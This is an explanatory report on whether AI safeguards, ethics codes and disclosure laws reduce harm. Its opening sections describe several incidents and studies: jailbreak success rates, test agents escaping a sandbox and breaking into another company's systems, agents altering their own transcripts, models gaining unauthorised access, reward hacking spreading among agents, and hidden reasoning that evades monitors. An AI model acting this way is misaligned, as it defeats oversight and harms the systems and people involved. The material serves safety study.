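The evidence on single layers is better than the evidence on combinations. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, and report that developers increasingly combine them with safety training and monitoring. They give no figure for how much harm the combination prevents.

One of the few measured trends concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) used developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate of attacks fell slightly, but skilled attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, each would have had just under a 7% chance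 of success. Safeguards that stop 93% of attempts can therefore still fail against half of the attackers who try ten times. The models tested are now more than a year old, so current rates may be quite different.

The same update cites research in which sophisticated attacks defeated several layers of safeguards using methods designed to break each one. A well-informed attacker is a common cause in the formula, because one person can study all the layers and plan around them.

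An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests how much a missing layer can matter. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on a monitoring system that the company now runs but did not run then. OpenAI believes the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though this is the company's own estimate and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

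The agents had also looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own work. According to Henry, the evaluator METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. A monitor that reads such transcripts depends partly on the agents not altering them.

Several layers of safeguard can be missing or fail at the same time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. A mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment gave them access to the internet. The models were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, which Anthropic counts as an alignment problem. Removing the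 cyber safeguards for the tests had made safety depend more on the other layers.

### When one agent's failure spreads

Failures can also pass from one AI agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, along with instructions not to cheat. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw that an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

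In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between the groups. The experiments that changed only what agents saw are stronger evidence that cheating spreads. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem in the network experiment cheated.

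These results are a warning to companies that use several agents to check one another. Suppose a company gives three agents the same job and relies on at least one being honest. If each cheats independently 7% of the time, all three cheat in about 0.03% of cases. If the first cheats 7% of the time and the other two each cheat 94% of the time after seeing its cheat accepted, all three cheat in about 6% of cases, roughly 180 times as often. The calculation combines rates from different experiments, so it only illustrates how large the effect could be.

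Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats broke the rule themselves. Vaid suggests that even rejected work can show other agents a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat cut cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. But warnings worked far less well after the automated check had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then.

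A single sentence in the instructions could also lead agents to cheat. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that had no earlier work to see and were not given that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated. A company that gives all its agents the same instructions could create a common cause of cheating in this way.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that mixing models from different developers could slow the spread of cheating. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a model that resists in one setting may not in another. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a planted cheat, so they cannot show how often cheating would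 start and spread in ordinary use.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside a controlled experiment, in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. It cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear, since the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

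### Monitors that weaken together

Many monitors read a model's outputs and written reasoning, so they could all become less useful if models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) warns that this may happen in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model formed a plan this way, five monitors that read its written reasoning could all miss it.

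Developers can also weaken a monitor by using it in training. If they penalise a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it and still produce the unwanted output, as Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 update. A monitor kept out of training gives a more independent check.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. These should have different weaknesses from monitors that read text, which makes them attractive as an extra layer. Anthropic already uses some in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

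### What developers of AI agents do

To find out how developers handle these problems in practice, Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 people at IBM who build AI agents. Each developer chose a risk that their team had tried to reduce, mapped its causes and consequences, and listed the controls for each. The researchers grouped the controls into five strategies:

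- Limit the agent's freedom. Some developers required users to approve risky actions, or gave the agent fewer tools and easier tasks. Fifteen restricted it to predetermined steps, responses or formats.
- Reduce errors and recover from them. Fourteen added checks on the agent's work, for example by a second AI. Others set time limits or let the agent try again.
- Strengthen security around data and tools. Developers gave agents only the permissions their users had, and removed sensitive information from inputs and outputs.
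- Prevent misunderstandings between people and agents. Thirteen made the agent's steps or sources visible, and six helped users write clearer requests.
- Apply ordinary good practice from software engineering and language-model development, such as code review, testing and backups.

Many of the controls were built on language models, and 17 developers worried that they were inconsistent. One described such a control as "another point of failure". A checker built on the same model as the agent might misread a document in the same way, but a permission setting that prevents the agent from deleting files would still work. The setting has to be part of the software because an agent can ignore a rule that appears only in its instructions.

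The controls also tended to restrict the qualities that made the agents useful. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and maintaining performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering cost. Nine had put off work on risks because of time pressure, and 15 said they had limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that lay outside their role. Pressures like these can weaken several layers at once, even if the layers are technically unrelated.

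All the developers worked for one company and already had experience addressing risks, so they may have been more careful than most. The study also relied on their own accounts and did not measure whether the controls reduced harm. Ten of the developers struggled to assess risks in their own products because they lacked suitable test data or benchmarks, so it was hard to know whether their controls were sufficient.

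## Do ethical principles and codes change what developers do?

Principles and codes work only if they change what people do, whereas filters and permission settings work whether or not the people who install them care about ethics. For example, a developer has to read that AI should be fair and build something different as a result. This is the step from document to conduct in the outcome chain. A few researchers have tested it in experiments, and others have looked for it inside companies.

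### What the principles say

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Companies had written 19 of the sets and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, professional bodies, charities and others.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explanation, disclosure, communication |
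| Justice and fairness | 68 | Absence of bias, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | Protection of personal information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
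| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. Some of this agreement comes from how the researchers grouped words. Recommendations to use unbiased data and to offer redress after a wrong decision both count towards justice and fairness, yet an employer could follow either without the other. The documents that called for transparency also differed over what to disclose, from source code to a system's limitations. Data-protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions.

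The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 40% of the documents. No African or South American country had issued one of its own. In Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry's ethical commitments*, Emmanuel Goffi of the Global AI Ethics Institute objects to calling such principles universal when "a handful of Western stakeholders" decided them.

Rees and Müller (2022), in *All that glitters is not gold*, closely examined four documents, from Google, the British government, the EU and the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. They found few practical measures for applying the principles or monitoring compliance. They write that requiring AI to be robust "is akin to telling a human to be good". Their comparison also shows how hard it is to establish what such documents say. Rees and Müller record fairness as missing from the EU's principles, although the EU guidelines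 name it as one of their four principles.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Many AI principles closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that this resemblance gives AI principles more credibility than they deserve. In his view, medical principles work as well as they do because of four things that AI development lacks.

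One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors and patients share an aim. Both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells a hiring tool owes its main duty to its shareholders, and its customers are employers. The applicants who are rejected are neither shareholders nor customers. Mittelstadt says that ethical decisions then become a competition between interests. He acknowledges that private hospitals and drug companies also need to make money, but says that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to do so.

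Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to clearer rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and in the United States the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. AI developers come from many disciplines with different traditions, and they may never see the people their decisions affect.

The third gap is a lack of methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, written policies and precedents, so a doctor rarely has to reason from a principle alone. An AI developer may have nothing more specific than the principle that a system should be fair. Suppose that 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women who apply for a job have the experience it requires. A hiring tool that recommends exactly those people treats all qualified applicants alike, but it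 recommends women at only 60% of the rate for men. To equalise the rates at 24 in 100, the tool would have to turn down six qualified men and recommend six women without the experience for every 100 men and 100 women who apply. People can sincerely defend either version as fair, and the developer can't tell from the principle which one to build.

Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued or lose their licence to practise. Professional bodies for computing can expel a member, but in most countries that person can go on working as before.

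Mittelstadt argues from comparison and did not measure whether AI principles had changed anything. His argument also dates from 2019, and governments have since passed laws that supply some of the missing accountability. He wants to keep principles and build institutions around them, including licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent ethical audits and case studies of real products. He also wants AI ethics to examine companies and their business models, because employers limit what individual developers can do.

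### Testing a general code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

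Everyone then faced 11 situations, most based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one situation, they chose between copying company code to a personal hard drive to work on it at home and staying late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection by regulators.

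The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The table shows the results for both groups.

| Choice | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it | Students with the code | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
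| Copy company code to a personal drive | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |

Two in five professionals were willing to write the test-evading software. Not knowing that ethics matters seems an unlikely reason, since 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With students and professionals combined, the results for the test-evading software are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall to a 16-point rise in the share willing to write it. A study would need roughly 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%. The largest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code chose one of the actions, compared with 50% of those without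 it. But with 11 questions, at least one gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. After McNamara and colleagues corrected for the number of questions, the gap was not statistically significant.

The comparison group had also heard that their imaginary employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general reminder. A comparison with no reminder might have produced a different result. Participants reported what they would do, and they faced no consequences for ignoring the code. In other fields, several similar experiments have found that people make fewer unethical decisions when they have a code, while others have found no effect.

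Remembering a real scandal was associated with a clearer difference in students' decisions. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about such cases could work better than a code. It might, but the study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who remembered it may have already cared more about ethics.

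### Testing questions about a developer's own design

In a 2025 experiment, Guitton and other researchers asked 48 participants to design an automated legal process, then revise their designs using one of two ethical frameworks, assigned at random. The revised designs were rated as more responsible than the originals.

*Responsible automatically processable regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) had presented one of the two frameworks the year before. The framework covers rules that computers can apply, such as benefits law built into an online calculator, and sets out 13 types of problem. For each, it gives questions to ask about the project and ways to reduce the problem.

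Vague wording is one of the 13. British drivers, for instance, should overtake only when there is "a suitable gap", but a computer needs a distance in metres for a given speed. One question in the framework is whether the system allows for several valid readings of the law and warns someone when they lead to very different outcomes. The framework recommends that people with different backgrounds independently mark the vague passages, write down their interpretations, and try to agree on one. If they can't, the system should reflect all their interpretations. Other questions are whether developers can update the system when the law changes, and whom they consulted when in doubt.

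Random assignment between two frameworks can show which works better, but not how much either helped, because people often improve a design just by going over it again. Measuring the framework's own effect requires a group that revises for the same length of time without one. Raters might also reward a design for mentioning the problems on the framework's list, even if the system would work no better. Since Guitton helped write one of the frameworks, a replication by researchers with no connection to either would be useful.

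Even if the frameworks account for much of this result, it is compatible with the one for the ACM code. Most developers probably know without a code that evading an inspection is wrong. Those who agree to do it may be thinking about their jobs or their employer's orders, which a list of principles doesn't change. Someone designing a benefits calculator, however, may not have noticed that the law is vague, and a question can draw their attention to the problem while there is still time to fix it.

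The tasks also differed. McNamara and colleagues offered two fixed actions, so participants could not propose a better third one, whereas a designer can add an appeal route or consult a lawyer. The two experiments suggest that structured questions are more promising for problems people overlook than for problems they choose to ignore. A direct test would have three groups work on the same design, one with the general code, one with the questions and one with neither.

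A review of 106 AI frameworks, checklists and similar tools, cited by Guitton and colleagues, found that most had not turned their principles into clear questions and remedies.

### Codes and ethics staff inside companies

Companies can enforce their codes, which the experiments did not do. *Bad apples, bad cases, and bad barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined the results of many studies of unethical decisions at work. According to Mittelstadt, it found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes were associated with less unethical behaviour only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. The studies were not about AI, and companies that enforce codes may also be better run in other ways. Even so, the finding fits the ACM experiment, in which the code was not enforced.

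de Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, searched the web for evidence that companies had acted on their principles. He chose 24 companies with substantial AI expertise of their own. Nineteen had published principles, and the other five had committed themselves only by joining the Partnership on AI, an industry-led coalition with its own set. The 19 promised much the same things, and all but three of them covered at least four of five themes: fairness, transparency, security, privacy and accountability.

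Only about three of the 24 companies, all among the largest, had taken what de Laat considered valuable steps towards putting the principles into practice. They mainly contributed new software tools, which they released for others to use. A search of public sources can miss work that companies keep private, so the true number may be higher. But a company can also publish a tool for detecting bias without requiring its own teams to use it, or to delay a product when the tool finds bias.

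For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff who work on ethics inside companies. They found that company policies, everyday practice and results were often only loosely connected, so ethics staff could be left to persuade each product manager individually. Product launches took priority, and ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

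Developers' knowledge of the principles also varies with their role. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of them members of AI development teams, in August and September 2024. Product managers, requirements analysts (who work out what a system must do) and researchers were generally more familiar with the principles. Software testers and security staff knew less about most of them, apart from those on privacy and data protection. This could matter in practice, because a tester who has never thought about fairness may not check whether a hiring tool treats women differently.

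Developers who know an ethical principle may lack the authority to act on it. Baldwin and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 academic papers which found that many practitioners were unsure who was responsible for ethical problems. They also cite interview studies in which developers often relied on informal advice from colleagues. In another study they review, a quarter of participants from marginalised groups did not feel able to intervene when an ethical issue arose. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), based on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners, concluded that ethical guidelines had not reached everyday engineering work.

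All of these studies rely on what people said about their own work, and Baldwin and colleagues recruited many of their participants through an online survey platform. But the obstacles are similar to those the IBM developers described, including time pressure and unclear responsibility. An employer could fix most of these, for example by giving ethics staff the right to delay a launch or by counting their work in promotion decisions.

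### Ethical instructions for AI agents

Developers have begun to write ethical instructions for AI coding agents as well as for each other. Many software projects include configuration files that tell these agents how to behave. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With the help of a language model, the researchers found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

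Most of the statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability. They mainly protected developers, maintainers and other people involved in the project, whereas public ethics frameworks are meant to protect users and society. For instance, an instruction to record every code change helps the next programmer but may not help a job applicant whom the finished program rejects.

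No one has tested whether agents follow these instructions. Vaid's experiments on reward hacking give some reason to doubt it, since almost all the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat despite instructions not to. Testing instructions on agents should be easier than testing codes of ethics on people, because a researcher can examine the code an agent writes instead of asking what it would do.

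### Ethics review as a condition of funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review makes researchers consider ethics before they start. Applicants to a large AI grant programme at the university must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments on the proposal and may ask for changes. Researchers cannot receive the money until they complete the process.

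Ordinary university ethics boards mostly protect the people who take part in a study. They might approve a project on face recognition because its volunteers gave consent, without asking who would later use the technology. The Stanford panel was set up to consider those wider effects.

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) described the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, dual use (harmful uses of research meant for good purposes) and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

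In the Stanford review, researchers must answer specific questions about their own projects or face a consequence, and both features seem to help elsewhere. Evidence that the review works is still limited. There was no comparison group of unreviewed proposals, and researchers may overstate the influence of a panel that their university runs. They may also change a proposal without changing the system they build.

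A company could copy the arrangement by withholding a project's budget until its team had answered similar questions. But a company reviewing its own products has more to lose from a delay than a university panel does. Mittelstadt notes that most methods for building values into technology had been tried mainly in universities, and that businesses may drop ethical considerations when they conflict with profit.

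### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of ethics washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing". The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, quoted by de Laat, defines it as the "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour". Critics usually claim that the principles change little and that companies publish them to improve their image and to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary.

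The first claim has decent support, at least for principles that nobody enforces. Luke Munn, a University of Queensland researcher quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the principles "toothless" because breaking them has no consequences. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute says companies' only incentive to behave well is the fear of bad publicity, which rarely affects their share price.

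The second claim is harder to establish because it concerns motives. A company might sincerely adopt a principle and then fail to apply it for the reasons its ethics staff describe, while a company that cares only about its image might do something useful to protect it. Mittelstadt finds the charge "difficult to dismiss" and points out that a company gives up nothing by signing a vague code but can improve its reputation at once. Whatever the company's motive, such codes can give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

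De Laat replies that the charge does not fit the three or so companies that developed and released tools. About ten of his 24 companies had also publicly supported government regulation, which counts against the view that principles are only a way to avoid it. But most of these wanted rules to focus on high-risk uses, and a company can support regulation in general while lobbying against a particular law. Better evidence of sincerity would be a case in which a principle cost a company money, for example because it turned down a contract or delayed a profitable product.

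Another reply is that published principles can be useful even if a company adopted them cynically, because employees and outsiders can hold the company to them. Hanna cites the Google workers who opposed the company's AI-related contracts with the Israeli government. Google's principles did not stop it from taking the work, but because they were public, the workers could use them to organise. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, admires those workers but thinks "the fact we need them means policy is failing us". She argues that protecting the public should be the job of legislators, not of employees willing to risk their careers.

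## How is disclosure supposed to reduce harm, and has it done so in other industries?

A review of 129 AI regulations from Europe, the United States and Canada, dating from July 2016 to October 2023, found that lawmakers treated transparency as a central means of reducing harm. Eighty-one of the regulations contained at least one transparency requirement. Of the 157 requirements, 35% were for risk assessments, 27% for disclosures (typically a notice that AI is in use), 16% for audits, 13% for inventories of the systems an organisation uses, and the rest for human oversight or red-teaming.

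This definition of transparency is broad because it includes assessments and inventories that an agency can complete without publishing them. Nine in ten of the regulations were American and more than half were not in force, so the review mostly shows what lawmakers hope transparency will achieve. Newer laws on frontier models also require developers to publish safety information. Whether such requirements reduce harm is easier to judge in industries that have had them for decades.

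### The action cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied US laws that make organisations publish specific facts in a standard format. They say such laws are meant to work through an "action cycle" between the disclosing organisation and the people who use the information. The table applies the cycle to a vendor of hiring software.

| Step | If it works | How it can break |
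|---|---|---|
| Publication | The vendor publishes how often its tool recommends men and women | The figures are false, late or incomplete |
| Notice | An employer sees them while choosing a tool | They sit in a database that employers never visit |
| Understanding | The employer sees that a rival tool has a smaller gap | Each vendor calculates the gap differently |
| Choice | The employer buys the rival tool | The employer cares only about price, or has a long contract |
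| Response | The vendor learns why it lost the sale and retrains its tool | The vendor blames its price and offers a discount |

If any step fails, job applicants are no better off. Suppose the vendor has 100 customers. Twenty read the figures, 10 of those understand them, and 2 of those are free to switch. The vendor loses two customers and may never connect the loss with the figures.

Disclosure can also change behaviour without reducing harm. Fung and colleagues give the example of shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, a change that does not prevent heart disease.

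People tend to use information only if it seems valuable, fits the way they already make decisions and is easy to understand. Since 1983, US employers have had to give workers data sheets about hazardous chemicals. One study cited in *Full Disclosure* found that workers could understand only about 60% of the contents. Even workers who understood the sheets often found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

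### Routes that do not depend on customers

People other than customers can also use the information. US banks must report their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Community groups, economists and regulators used these figures to show that lenders discriminated, and advocacy groups then pressed banks to change. Investors can sell a company's shares, journalists can publicise bad figures, and employees can organise around them, as the Google workers did with the company's published principles.

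Managers may respond to their own figures before anyone else does. When the US government made factories report toxic pollution, many had to add up their releases for the first time. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) report in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies reduced their pollution before the public or the press had reacted. They also warn that groups acting for the public may have their own agendas.

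### Mine safety: the same facts in a new place

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. They also had to file a separate notice within four business days whenever an inspector found an imminent danger. The mine-safety agency already published all this information on its website, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. The law therefore tested whether it matters where information is published.

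Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by the 151 companies covered by the law with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Relative to the other mines, citations (official notices of safety violations) per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, but labour productivity also fell by about 0.9%.

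Investors seem to be part of the explanation. A company's share price fell 0.41% on average around an imminent-danger notice, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds committed to socially responsible investment. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the researchers calling SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community". The safety agency's website ranked about 54,500th in traffic among US sites.

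The main rival explanation is the disaster that prompted the law, an explosion at a West Virginia mine that killed 29 people in April 2010. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity by 11%, with no new disclosure needed. Such a response could explain Christensen's result only if the disaster had alarmed SEC-registered companies more than others. Christensen and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups had responded to a 2006 safety law, which followed similar disasters but applied to every mine. The groups had also followed similar trends for the ten years before 2010.

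Mine operators report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could be because operators became more reluctant to report them. But citations, which government inspectors issue, fell too. Of the four cases here, mining provides the best evidence that disclosure reduced physical harm.

### Restaurant grades: a famous result in doubt

In January 1998, after a television report on filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a hygiene grade, usually A, B or C. Most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% as a result. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell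 by 20% compared with the rest of California.

The study became the standard example of successful disclosure, and Fung and colleagues used the grades as a model for other policies. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. Daniel Ho and two colleagues planned a randomised trial of grading in the Seattle area, but found that food-borne hospital admissions varied too much for a trial to detect even a 20% effect easily. They re-examined the Los Angeles data to learn why the effect had looked so clear there.

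*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. Shortly before grading began, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused by contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Infections then fell across the region. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

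| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, they found similar "effects" of grading in places that had not changed their grading policies. The original model had also assumed that food-borne illness outside Los Angeles followed the same trend as other digestive illness. When they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

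Jin and Leslie replied in a 2019 article of the same title that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with northern and central California. They accepted that it was not significant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that grading might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it would be odd for Orange County to benefit more than Los Angeles. The egg outbreak is a simpler explanation, especially since infections had started falling before 1998.

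Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on inspection scores and revenue, but Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures as evidence that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors had not just become more generous. Without that evidence, the higher scores are harder to interpret. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, which could reflect cleaner kitchens, more generous inspectors or both. In *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Ho found that New York's inspectors scored so differently from one another that the grades were unreliable.

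There is better evidence that diners respond to hygiene information when it is easy to see. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a San Francisco experiment in which posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. An explicit alert reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. These results support most of the action cycle, but the experiment did not establish whether fewer people fell ill.

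### Toxic pollution: did releases fall, or only reports of them?

A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how many pounds of each listed chemical a factory releases every year. Reported releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993, and many people credited the inventory.

The factories supply these figures themselves and may estimate them. Fung and colleagues note that reported pollution sometimes fell suddenly because a company had changed how it made its estimates, and that nobody systematically audited the data. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with government air-monitor readings and found that large reported drops were not always matched by similar drops in the readings. Errors can also make a factory look worse than it is. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that an apparent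 hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland was not real.

Even accurate totals can mislead because pounds do not measure danger. If a factory replaces 1,000 pounds of one chemical with 100 pounds of another that is 50 times as toxic, its reported releases fall by 90% but the hazard increases fivefold.

The figures in the Toxics Release Inventory at least partly reflect real pollution. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, linked higher reported releases to shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights. People also pay attention to the figures. When power plants and some other industries joined the inventory in 2000, home prices near the newly listed sites fell immediately, according to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018).

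If pollution did fall, disclosure may explain only part of the decline. In the 1990s, fourteen states began requiring factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?*, a study of about 31,000 plants, found that releases fell further at plants subject to those rules. Linda Bui, who studied oil refineries, concluded that public disclosure may have contributed to the decline in reported releases but was not its only cause.

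### Heart surgery: better scores and sicker patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both that year. Early studies in New York reported large improvements in quality.

A surgeon can improve their published death rate by operating better or by choosing healthier patients. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 90 have a 2% chance of dying in surgery and 10 very ill patients have a 20% chance. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected number of deaths is 3.8. Refusing the very ill patients lowers the published rate from 3.8% to 2%, but if those 10 have a 30% chance of dying without surgery, expected deaths among the 100 rise to 4.8. States adjust the rates for how ill patients are, but a surgeon can often see risks that do not appear in the records.

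Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little opportunity to select these patients. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

The report cards led to more bypass operations, but only for healthier patients. Patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse. Their chance of returning with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but showed no statistically significant rise in the other. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as the earlier studies had done, they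 also found an apparent improvement.

Surgeons' own accounts fit these results. In a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Sicker patients did benefit in one way, as they became more likely to go to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues' study covers only the first few years, and surgeons may have improved later. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012) points to later work suggesting that both patient selection and quality improvement occur when results are public. Publicity can motivate surgeons to avoid difficult cases as well as to improve.

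### The case against mandated disclosure

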